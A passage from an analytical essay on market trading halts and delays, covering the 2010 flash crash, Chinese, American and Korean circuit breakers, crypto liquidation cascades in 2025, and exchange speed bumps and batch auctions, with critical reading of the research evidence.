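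Trading firms' own automatic pauses were part of the reason. According to the final report, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to stop when prices moved beyond certain limits, and the fall in the index triggered many of these pauses. People at the firms then had to decide whether to resume. They worried that their price data might be wrong, that exchanges might later cancel some trades but not others, or that a disaster had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares.

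Each of these pauses was a sensible precaution for the firm, because it gave people time to check for errors, much as a review gate does. But a firm that stops trading also withdraws its offers to buy while other people's sell orders keep arriving, whereas Stop Logic halted buying and selling at the same time.

Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares, the first at $40.00, the next at $39.90 and so on down to $39.10. Someone sells 5,000 shares, which uses up the five highest offers and takes the price to $39.60. If the other five firms keep their offers open, the next seller gets $39.50. If their programs pause after a one per cent fall and withdraw those offers, the next seller has to take whatever other offers remain.

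Often the only quotes left were stub quotes. Some firms had to quote prices for buying and selling at all times, and when they did not want to trade, they met this duty with placeholders, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders were then filled at these placeholder prices. Many of those orders became market orders once triggered, so they could execute at any price.

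Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But in the preliminary findings, about 86 per cent of securities never fell as much as ten per cent below their 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares, made up about 70 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades after falls of 60 per cent or more.

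### One exchange slows down alone

The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trading in individual stocks. When a stock's price moved too far too quickly, it reached a "liquidity replenishment point", and automatic trading in that stock gave way to a slower process so that more people could offer to buy or sell. Slides by CFTC and SEC staff (2010) show that stocks were already hitting these points more often between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., before the steepest fall.

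But the same shares also traded on many other exchanges and private trading venues that did not slow down when New York did, so sellers could send their orders there instead of waiting. If most of the patient buyers were in New York, sellers who went elsewhere would find fewer buyers than if every venue had slowed down or none had.

The preliminary findings present two opposing views of the slowdown, that it worsened the fall by sending orders to venues with too few buyers, or that it gathered buyers in New York who absorbed some of the selling. Both effects could occur in the same share, and the balance would depend on how many orders waited. The exchange took the second view. According to the minutes of a June 2010 meeting (CFTC and SEC, 2010), its representative Joseph Mecane stressed that replenishment points reduce price swings and do not halt trading. He also maintained that firms offering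 to buy and sell had not left the market between 2:30 and 3:00. That is hard to reconcile with the final report's account of firms withdrawing, unless he meant only the firms on his own exchange.

Another rule made it easier to bypass a slow exchange. Exchanges normally had to pass an order on to a competitor that showed a better price, but they could stop doing so if the competitor repeatedly took more than one second to respond. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges used this right, called self-help, against NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange where most exchange-traded funds had their main listing. The investigators considered whether this cut sellers off from potential buyers and helped to explain why these funds fell so far. The rule makes sense when one exchange's computers break down, but in a crash it can lead other exchanges to avoid one that is slow.

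### Did five seconds end the crash?

In an October 2010 statement, CME Group credited the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders, which led to the rally. It also urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. The company had an obvious interest in showing that its safeguards had worked, but the official account of what happened in the futures market supports its explanation, since selling pressure eased and buying interest grew around the pause.

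The timing of the pause is weaker evidence that it stopped the fall than it first seems. The pause came exactly at the day's low, but this only means that prices rose afterwards. If they had kept falling, the low would have come later. Stop Logic also acts when buyers are unusually scarce, which may often be close to a turning point anyway. By 2:45, American shares cost about five per cent less than a few minutes earlier, although no news explained the drop. Some buyers would surely have noticed even without a pause.

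Comparing the E-mini with shares does not isolate the effect of the pause. Shares had no common pause and some kept falling, but they also traded in many places, and their prices depended on different firms, which had stopped buying. SPY is a closer comparison because it follows the same index as the E-mini, but arbitrageurs tie their prices together, so a pause in one can affect both.

Earlier pauses might offer better evidence. Stop Logic paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008, under conditions that the preliminary findings describe as similar. A researcher could compare how prices moved after those pauses and after falls that nearly triggered one. If prices recovered much more often after the pauses, the evidence for Stop Logic would be considerably stronger than the evidence from one afternoon.

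Aldrich and colleagues used a more detailed record of that afternoon than the official investigators did, reconstructing the order book (the list of all standing offers to buy and sell) to the millisecond. They largely agree with the official explanation that prices fell because a large sale was badly executed when traders were already nervous. They doubt the American government's later claim that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, helped cause the crash by placing large sell orders he did not mean to carry out. Those orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found that such orders had little or no effect on later prices. In their simulations, the risk of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who traded on a company's value.

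They are much less sure about the recovery. Public data feeds report trades to everyone in the market, and the researchers found that reports of some SPY trades were increasingly delayed as the crash went on. A trading program receiving these reports would have seen outdated prices mixed with current ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking these trades as late, as the rules required, so programs could tell which prices were old. According to the researchers, this marking began shortly after the Chicago pause, and the recovery followed immediately.

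Firms may therefore have stopped buying because they could not trust their data, and returned when the labels made the data usable again. This is quite plausible, since the final report describes firms that worried about faulty prices. If so, new information ended the crash, and the pause was either a coincidence or only one condition for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues explicitly allow for the second possibility, because the data problem may not have cleared up without the pause.

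They also call their evidence preliminary and tenuous. They could not see the programs firms used or which data feeds those programs relied on. The late reports might have been only a symptom of very heavy trading. They also report that prices rebounded almost immediately after trading resumed. If the rebound began before the labels appeared, the labels cannot have started it, although they may have kept it going.

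The pause probably helped, because with so few offers to buy, the market was in danger of falling much further, and Stop Logic interrupted trading just before a series of stop-loss sales. How much it helped is unknown. Without it, the recovery might have started a few seconds later, or only after another fall of several per cent. The evidence that uncoordinated pauses did harm is also incomplete, but it is easier to see how they removed buyers, and the final report relies on the firms' own descriptions of what they did.

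### When the bad news is real

A committee that advised both regulators judged that Stop Logic had worked well. But it thought five seconds might not be long enough after a major news event, as FOW reported in *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee told futures exchanges to examine their safeguards but did not ask for a complete redesign.

This doubt arises because buyers on 6 May only had to realise that nothing had happened. The price from a few minutes earlier was still a good guide to what the shares were worth. If a large bank had failed at 2:45, that price would have been useless. Traders would have needed to find out which other companies the bank owed money to, and no program could have worked that out from recent prices. After five seconds, the market would have reopened with the same sellers and equally uncertain buyers. A longer pause might help in such a case,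 but only if reliable information arrived before it ended.

Regulators wanted more pauses after the crash, covering every exchange at once. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. In June 2010 the SEC approved a pause for individual shares, which CNNMoney described in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a share's price moved by ten per cent within five minutes, all American exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rule dealt with what had gone wrong in New York, because impatient sellers could no longer avoid a pause by going to another exchange.

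The new pause, at five minutes, was also 60 times as long as the one in Chicago. It gave people at trading firms time to check their data and switch their programs back on, which five seconds had not. But it also delayed corrections. Accenture recovered from one cent to $39.51 in about a minute, so a five-minute halt that began at one cent would have kept that price on the screen for longer. The trigger therefore had to act early in a price drop, while some firms were still willing to buy.

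## Market-wide trading halts since 2015

Traders can see a market-wide halt coming, because it stops trading in all shares once an index has fallen by a published percentage. They could hardly have predicted the five-second pause of 2010, whose trigger depended on other people's stop-loss orders. As the index nears the limit, some traders may sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later, and their sales push the index closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, a rule meant to interrupt one feedback loop creates another, because each fall in the index gives traders more reason to sell before a halt.

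China abandoned market-wide halts in January 2016 after four trading days. The United States halted trading four times in March 2020 and kept its halt rule. Research on the magnet effect in both countries has produced conflicting results.

### Why traders might sell before a halt

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a hypothetical market with and without a halt rule. A draft with the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes the mechanism.

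Two investors disagree about what a share will pay out at the end of the day. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimist can sell some shares whenever the price falls and repay part of the debt. But if the price falls to a set limit, the market closes for the rest of the day. An optimist still in debt by then could not sell, and a further fall in the shares' value could wipe out everything. The optimist therefore has to sell enough shares to repay the debt before the market closes, and the only possible buyer is the pessimist.

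Suppose the optimist thinks a share is worth $100 and the pessimist thinks it is worth $90. While the market is open, the price in the model is the average of the two valuations, weighted by each investor's wealth. If the optimist owns 80 per cent of the wealth, the price is $98. When the market closes, the price has to be $90, because the pessimist must be willing to hold shares instead of lending money to the optimist. Both investors know this in advance, so as soon as a halt becomes reasonably likely, the optimist starts to sell and the price drops below $98, which makes a halt even more likely.

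Closing the market lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If the pessimist owned 80 per cent of it, the price in an open market would be $92, and closing the market would lower it by $2 instead of $8.

Halts also help in the model by making days with extreme price swings rarer, partly because a closed market can't fall any further, but they make medium-sized swings more common. In the 2024 version, investors as a group may gain or lose, depending on whether they trade mostly to share risk or to bet on mistaken beliefs. According to the draft, regulators will underestimate how often a new halt rule will stop the market if they choose its limit by counting how often prices fell that far in years without such a rule.

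In the basic model, a halt lasts until the end of the day. A trader who expects to be stuck for only 15 minutes has much less reason to rush to sell, so the magnet effect should be weaker for short halts.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues used trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest limit. Vereckey summarises the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school. Prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose as the market neared the limit, all of which the model predicts. But distance from the limit mostly reflects the size of the day's fall, and large falls tend to bring volatile prices and heavy trading whether or not a limit exists. There are also few examples from close to the limit. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working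 Group* (2021), which American exchanges and industry advisers wrote, lists only five days in those years when the S&P 500 fell by six per cent or more, all of them in March 2020.

### Four trading days in China

In 2015, China's CSI 300 index of large companies lost 45 per cent within three months. Regulators responded with a halt rule that took effect on 1 January 2016. A five per cent move in the index, up or down, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a seven per cent move would stop it for the rest of the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports when the index reached these limits.

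| Date | Five per cent limit | Trading resumed | Seven per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January 2016 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January, shares traded for only about 13 minutes. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

Something similar had happened in the United States in October 1997, when a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5 per cent, stopped trading for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index lost another 200 points and reached a second limit, which closed the market for the day. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, people in the industry came to believe that the limits were too low and too close together, and that the threat of closing for the day may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the limits to 10, 20 and 30 per cent in 1998.

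China's limits were again low and only two percentage points apart. During the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had 15 minutes to prepare and knew that a small further fall would close the market until the next day.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, looked for the magnet effect in more than 30 million observations of trading in individual Chinese shares. They found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit. The effect was larger at the seven per cent limit than at the five per cent limit, as one would expect if traders fear a long closure more than a short one. It remained after they controlled for separate price limits on individual shares and for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling. Risky shares and shares that were hard to sell were affected more than others.

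Jian and colleagues found a more mixed result in second-by-second prices of index futures. As the index fell towards a limit, neither the chance of a further price fall nor ordinary volatility increased, but sudden price jumps became more likely. In a control period without the rule, when the index moved far enough that the rule would have stopped trading, the distance from the hypothetical limit had no significant effect on jumps. Near the real limits, more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of standing offers hardly changed.

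The two studies differ on whether prices drifted downwards faster near a limit, but some change appeared there in both. Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of volatility, so a market falling in sudden steps could still look stable by that measure.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, compared A-shares, the main class of Chinese shares, with B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. They concluded that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation.

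All three studies rely on the same two days, even with 30 million observations. A rumour that frightened investors on the morning of 7 January could have affected thousands of shares at once. Jian and colleagues have the most convincing evidence on jumps because they found no major economic news in the period and had a control period. The rule also came into force when investors were already nervous, so the same limits might have done less damage in a calmer year. Still, a magnet effect at the seven per cent limit is the most plausible explanation for the market closing again within about a minute of reopening.

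### Four halts in March 2020

When the S&P 500 falls seven per cent from the previous day's close, exchanges in the United States halt trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. They halt trading for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. Each of the two lower limits can trigger only one halt a day, so after the first halt the index can fall almost another six percentage points before the next, which traders know will also be short.

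The coronavirus pandemic triggered the first of these limits four times in ten days. The figures, from the Working Group, are changes from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

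Automatic messages halted trading on the stock exchanges, but people coordinated the wider market. Staff from exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before each halt and stayed on it until trading in all shares had resumed. The futures exchange in Chicago halted its contracts manually after hearing the announcement, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded in these gaps. When the halts ended, shares reopened with auctions. The futures exchange later changed its rules so that futures would reopen five minutes before shares, giving share traders a recent price to work from.

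The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Second-to-second changes in quoted prices were unusually large on all four days but shrank quickly after the reopening auctions. All shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the members were judging a rule that their own exchanges operated, and large trading firms and fund managers advised them. They also had no estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

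The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reached a similar conclusion in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. It compared shares near the bottom of the S&P 500 with shares just outside it, before and after the halts. Selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed, with similar results in both groups. But the halts stopped both groups, so the comparison can test whether index membership mattered but can't show whether halting caused these changes. Firms that normally offer to buy and sell were also more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single shares.

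*Difference-in-differences* studies try to solve this problem by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applied this method to detailed trading records from March 2020 and concluded that the halts helped on balance. The halts increased volatility and the gap between the best buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed, but they also raised trading volume and encouraged purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The comparison is hard to make well because the halts covered every American share, leaving no unaffected ones in the same market. The initial rise in volatility need not contradict the Working Group, since prices could swing for a few minutes and then settle.

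Chen is more sceptical. He told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the limit in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

Both industry bodies reject the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group argues mainly that the index fell past seven per cent after reopening but stopped short of 13 per cent, so neither limit seems to have attracted it. This doesn't show whether traders rushed to sell before trading halted at seven per cent. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, because bad news had arrived overnight. The index approached the limit slowly only on 18 March, when it took about two hours. The March 2020 halts therefore provide little evidence about how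 traders behave when they watch a halt approach.

### Calmer prices or a smaller fall

A market can become calmer without losing less. If a price falls by a hundredth of a per cent every second, each change is tiny, but the price loses about six per cent in ten minutes. On 12 March 2020, the S&P 500 recovered a little after the halt and then fell again, closing 2.5 percentage points below the level that triggered the halt. On 18 March, it also fell further after reopening but closed well above that day's trigger level. None of the March 2020 results measures how far the index would have fallen if trading had continued.

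European data have the same limitation. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, written for ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) examined trading halts, mostly in single securities, across a sample of 10,000 shares and other securities between April and December 2016. Prices were less volatile after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. Halts often follow unusual bursts of volatility that tend to fade anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the benefit of halts.

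Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish price swings that reflect new information about a company's value from temporary swings caused by uninformed trading. Halts work better against temporary swings, such as the one in 2010. When a swing reflects real news, prices may move sharply once trading resumes.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) uses a simulation to show how much a halt can achieve in a favourable case. The simulated market had 1,000 simple trading programs, and some of their orders were turned into mistaken sales for a limited time. Falling prices also set off stop-loss sales. Without an effective halt, the price fell by about 21 per cent on average. A halt triggered by a one per cent fall within a set period reduced the average fall to about three per cent. With a ten per cent trigger over the same period, the halt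 made no difference, because the price fell too slowly to set it off.

The model's assumptions nearly guarantee that waiting helps. The mistaken sales end at a fixed time even if the market is closed, and the stop-loss sales become rarer as time passes, so both subside during a halt. The programs also can't foresee a halt and sell before it, which rules out the magnet effect.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

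South Korea has recently had more market-wide halts than China and the United States combined. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counted a halt on 7 July 2026 as the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever for KOSPI, the country's main share index. By 6 November, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) counted 11 in the year, but The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted ten. The lower count may omit one, because The Korea Times called the 13 July halt the seventh in *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) and used the same number for the halt on 28 July.

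Trading stops for 20 minutes when the KOSPI has been down at least eight per cent for a minute. According to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), traders can cancel orders during the halt but not enter new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows.

South Korea also has a measure called a sidecar, which applies only to computer-driven trading. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes its use on 23 November. If index futures are down by at least five per cent for a minute, program trading stops for five minutes while other investors can keep trading. This should help most if programs that react to one another are driving the fall.

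On 4 March 2026, a sidecar, which pauses program trading for five minutes, began at 9:06 a.m., but the index kept falling and the whole market halted at 11:19. The index fell as much as 12.65 per cent below the previous close, according to the Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*. On 7 July, the sidecar began at 10:23 a.m. and the market-wide halt at 1:51 p.m., and the index fell as much as 8.19 per cent. The sidecars may have slowed these falls, but they did not stop them.

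On 6 November, the market-wide halt came before the sidecar instead of after it. The whole market halted three minutes after opening, and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports a sidecar shortly after trading resumed. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that the index closed down 6.02 per cent. Two makers of memory chips account for more than half of the index, and investors were worried that the results of the American midterm elections would slow spending on AI data centres. A 20-minute halt could give them time to think about this news, but they still couldn't know whether the spending would slow.

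These halts suggest that eight per cent was a low limit for such a volatile year. Chen advises setting wider limits in volatile markets, because a tight limit repeatedly triggers the magnet effect. Researchers could also test that idea better with the Korean data than with the American data, by comparing days that narrowly missed the limit with days that reached it. On 3 March, for example, the KOSPI fell by 7.24 per cent without triggering a halt.

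### Separate halts in August 2015

The American rule covers all shares at once, partly because separate halts can distort prices, as they did on the morning of 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that before the stock market opened, SPY had fallen more than five per cent below its previous close and E-mini futures had reached their lower price limit. The S&P 500 never fell far enough that day to trigger a market-wide halt.

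Instead, a newer rule halted trading in individual securities. It sets a permitted price range around a security's average price over the previous five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at or beyond the edge of that range for 15 seconds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the regulator counted 1,278 halts on the morning of August 24. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three each. The other 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had none.

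If a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it owns, arbitrageurs can buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match again. To do this, they need to know the shares' prices and have somewhere to sell them. But InvestmentNews reports that nearly half of the shares the funds owned did not begin trading at the New York opening, because the exchange's safeguards delayed them. Arbitrageurs then had to guess what the funds were worth, and a cautious firm would offer a low price or none. When a fund's price fell out of its permitted range, the fund stopped trading too, and firms lost another price they could use.

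SEC chair Mary Jo White said that some funds traded far below the value of their assets (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*). *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, also describes abnormal price moves in the first hour of trading, although the market worked for most of the day.

The halts were only part of the cause. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile that morning even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time. Falling prices also triggered the halts, so the funds with the most halts would probably have had bad prices anyway. Still, halting a fund and the shares it holds at different times plausibly makes arbitrage harder. In March 2020, by contrast, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading at the same time.

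A halt on one exchange can spread to others even when no rule requires them to stop. In ESMA's European data, when a share's main exchange halted, trading in it almost stopped elsewhere because traders waited for the main exchange's auction. In 2010, by contrast, some sellers had moved away from the slower New York exchange. Traders are more likely to wait when they trust the auction to produce a good price soon.

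### Forced selling without a halt in October 2025

The world's cryptocurrency exchanges trade day and night and have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025, a surprise US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports set off a crash. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that more than $19 billion in positions were forcibly closed within 24 hours.

Many of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can hold much larger positions than their deposits would buy. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a price fall of about ten per cent causes a loss of $1,000, the trader's whole deposit. To protect itself, the exchange automatically closes such positions before losses exceed deposits, which is called liquidation. Each forced sale can lower the price and trigger the next. If ordinary liquidation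 can't cover the losses, the exchange can also close profitable positions on the opposite side, a last resort known as auto-deleveraging.

These exchanges act immediately because they may be unable to collect debts later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that such collection is often impossible when customers keep control of their own assets. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging that day, in waves within about five minutes.

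The measured gain was low, although the crash looks like a textbook case of runaway growth. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimated the gain directly from Hyperliquid's public record of every trade and forced sale. The gain is the effect of a sale on the price, multiplied by the amount of further selling that such a price change would force. Suppose $10 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, and that fall forces another $1.5 million of sales. The gain is then 0.15, and further rounds of forced sales bring the total to about $11.8 million. Garcia Seuma's main estimates of the gain were about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the crash.

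The selling was still very fast. Of the forced sales after the crash began, 88 per cent took place within 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63 per cent of the forced selling outside the public order book, where it could not push down the price in the usual way. This reduced how much further selling each forced sale triggered, without slowing the sales themselves. If people had needed to approve each liquidation, the system would probably have held many losing positions for most of the crash.

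The estimate covers only one exchange and one crash, and comes from a single-author preprint. Sales on Hyperliquid could also lower prices elsewhere, forcing more sales there and affecting Hyperliquid in turn, so the gain of the whole crypto market may have been higher. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, so repeating the measurement there would be difficult.

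The gain would not have made a good alarm for a halt either. The theory predicts that amplification rises in proportion to the gain estimated beforehand, which would give a slope of one. Across seven crypto crashes, Garcia Seuma instead found a slope of −0.24, with a range of uncertainty from −0.77 to 0.28. One reason is that price impact and the amount of selling waiting to be triggered tended to move in opposite directions.

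A trading program can respond to a loss by stopping trading instead of liquidating its holdings. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested limits on language-model trading agents in a simulated market. When agents had to stop after losing three per cent of a full position, they no longer made two price shocks worse. The paper recommends that such limits should halt an agent's trading but leave its holdings unsold.

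The simulation also included a false news headline. Checking the headline against a second source stopped the agents from reacting, but if the check failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs. When loss limits and a fast automatic halt were added, no run crashed. The fast halt produced false alarms, stopping a group of 400 agents based on Google's Gemini models 2.4 times an hour in calm markets. A crypto exchange can't rely on halts alone, because a borrower's position keeps losing money during a halt, and once the deposit is gone somebody else has to cover the losses.

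## Speed bumps and batch auctions on exchanges

Trading halts begin only after prices have moved sharply, whereas speed bumps delay orders all day, often by less than a thousandth of a second. They are among the purest examples of an action delay in real markets. But exchanges introduced them to protect slower traders from faster ones, and most of the research is about whether they do. Very few studies count crashes, and the main one that does excluded crashes that hit many shares at once.

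### How 350 microseconds protect an order

IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming and outgoing messages through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, or millionths of a second (Zhu, 2022, *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*).

The delay mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices automatically follow the best prices on all American exchanges. Suppose an investor has a pegged order to buy a share on IEX, and the share becomes cheaper on another exchange. For a moment the investor's price is too high, and a fast trader who has seen the change could sell at that stale price, which traders call sniping. But the fast trader's order must first pass through the coil, while IEX recalculates pegged prices without this delay, so the investor's order normally has its new price before the fast trader's order arrives. According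 to the SEC, the speed bump exists to give IEX time to update these prices.

The protection therefore comes from exempting IEX's own repricing from the delay. If that repricing were also delayed by 350 microseconds, the fast trader would be as far ahead as before. The exemption is narrow. According to the SEC's approval order, IEX redesigned its service for forwarding orders to other exchanges so that it crosses the speed bump as an outside competitor would.

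A delay helps ordinary fixed-price orders much less. Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares at $100.01 and good news raises their value to $100.10. A fast trader's order to buy them reaches the exchange 100 microseconds after the news, and the firm's cancellation arrives five microseconds later. Without a delay, the fast trader gains $90 at the firm's expense.

| Rule | Purchase takes effect | Cancellation takes effect | Sale at the old price? |
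|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 µs | 105 µs | Yes |
| 350 µs for both | 450 µs | 455 µs | Yes |
| 350 µs for the purchase only | 450 µs | 105 µs | No |
| Auction every tenth of a second | Next auction | Before the same auction | Almost never |

Zhu cites a study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill of 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, which found about one such race a minute in each of the largest British shares. The most common length was five to ten microseconds, so a gap of five microseconds is realistic. These races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, but cost investors only around 0.0042 per cent of the value traded, or 42 pence on £10,000.

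### Delays that apply only to some orders

An exchange can protect fixed-price offers by delaying orders that would trade against them while processing cancellations immediately. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* argues that firms would then cancel every mispriced offer before snipers, the traders who try to exploit such offers, could trade on it. The delay has to be longer than the firm's speed disadvantage, which is only five microseconds in the paper's example.

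The objection to such a rule is that it favours professional firms that offer to buy and sell, because they could show an attractive price and withdraw it while an investor's order was still waiting. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan for a four-millisecond delay of this kind on Cboe's EDGA exchange, calling it discriminatory. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha let traders pay for an order type that bypassed its speed bump. Zhu reports that Chen, Foley and colleagues found this raised profits for fast firms at the expense of their competitors and made the market as a whole worse.

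Some exchanges also vary the delay at random. *Speed Bumps*, a university course page, describes this as the usual design outside IEX. If the exchange in the example drew a separate delay of up to 1,000 microseconds for each message, the firm's cancellation would arrive first 49.5 per cent of the time despite being sent later. But the fast trader could send ten copies of the order to improve the odds of drawing a short delay, which would cut the firm's chance to about nine per cent. The exchange would need a rule against such copies to keep traders from competing on the number of messages they send rather than on speed.

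### Auctions many times a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on continuous trading and propose a larger change, replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Each auction would match all waiting orders at a single price, as the auction that reopened the E-mini in 2010 did, but the auctions would run perhaps every tenth of a second.

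In the example, the purchase and the cancellation would fall on different sides of an auction deadline only about one time in 20,000. Otherwise, both would arrive before the same auction, so the firm's offer would be gone when the exchange set the price.

In a batch auction, even a firm that forgot to cancel its offer would lose less. Suppose two fast traders want its shares and one is five microseconds ahead. In continuous trading, the first buys them at $100.01 and the second gets nothing. In an auction, the second can outbid the first, so both have to bid close to $100.10, and most of the gain goes to the firm. If they bid the same price, they share the purchase, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains.

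*Libra* (2019) gives a formula for batch auctions that choose between equal orders at random. If the interval lasts *L*, a trader who is slower by *d* wins with probability (*L* − *d*)/2*L*, provided *d* is no longer than *L*. With a gap of five microseconds, this is 25 per cent for a ten-microsecond interval and almost 50 per cent for a tenth of a second. The interval must therefore be much longer than the usual gap between traders to give the slower one a nearly equal chance. But longer intervals leave prices out of date, so *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the total cost as U-shaped, highest for very short and very long intervals.

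*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with batch auctions. Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and IntelligentCross, an American private trading venue, has matched some orders about once a millisecond since 2018. In a laboratory market that Zhu describes, Aldrich and Vargas found that batch auctions led to less sniping, lower trading costs and steadier spreads (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) than continuous trading. However, *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) concludes that neither system is best by every measure or for every group of traders.

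### What happened when exchanges changed speed

The best-known studies of IEX cover the weeks in 2016 when it became a national exchange. When the SEC (2016) approved this change, it also required other trading venues to honour prices that were subject to a small delay. IEX had used its speed bump since 2013 as a private venue, so the studies compare the market before and after IEX's prices became binding on other venues, not the same exchange with and without a delay.

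IEX phased shares in by the first letter of their trading symbol. Apart from ten early test cases, shares with symbols starting with Y or Z were added on 29 August, V to X on 31 August, and the rest on 2 September. The first letter has little to do with how a share trades, so the rollout was close to a random experiment. However, most shares changed on the last date, so another event that week could have affected the results.

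*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) found that trading costs fell on average, and fell more for shares that had already traded heavily on IEX. Losses to faster or better-informed traders also fell, but the results on how well prices reflected information were mixed. These findings broadly agree with a model in *Order protection through delayed messaging* (Aldrich et al., 2017), which predicts more accurate prices and lower trading costs.

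Zhu compared about ten trading days on either side of the phase-in and also found a benefit, but only after statistical adjustments. Quoted spreads did not change significantly. The effective spread, which measures what traders pay relative to the fair price just before a trade, fell across the market after the adjustments, but the unadjusted market average rose from 0.39 to 0.40 per cent. Zhu's text also reports a fall in cancelled orders across the market, but the accompanying table shows a rise, so that result is poor evidence of less sniping.

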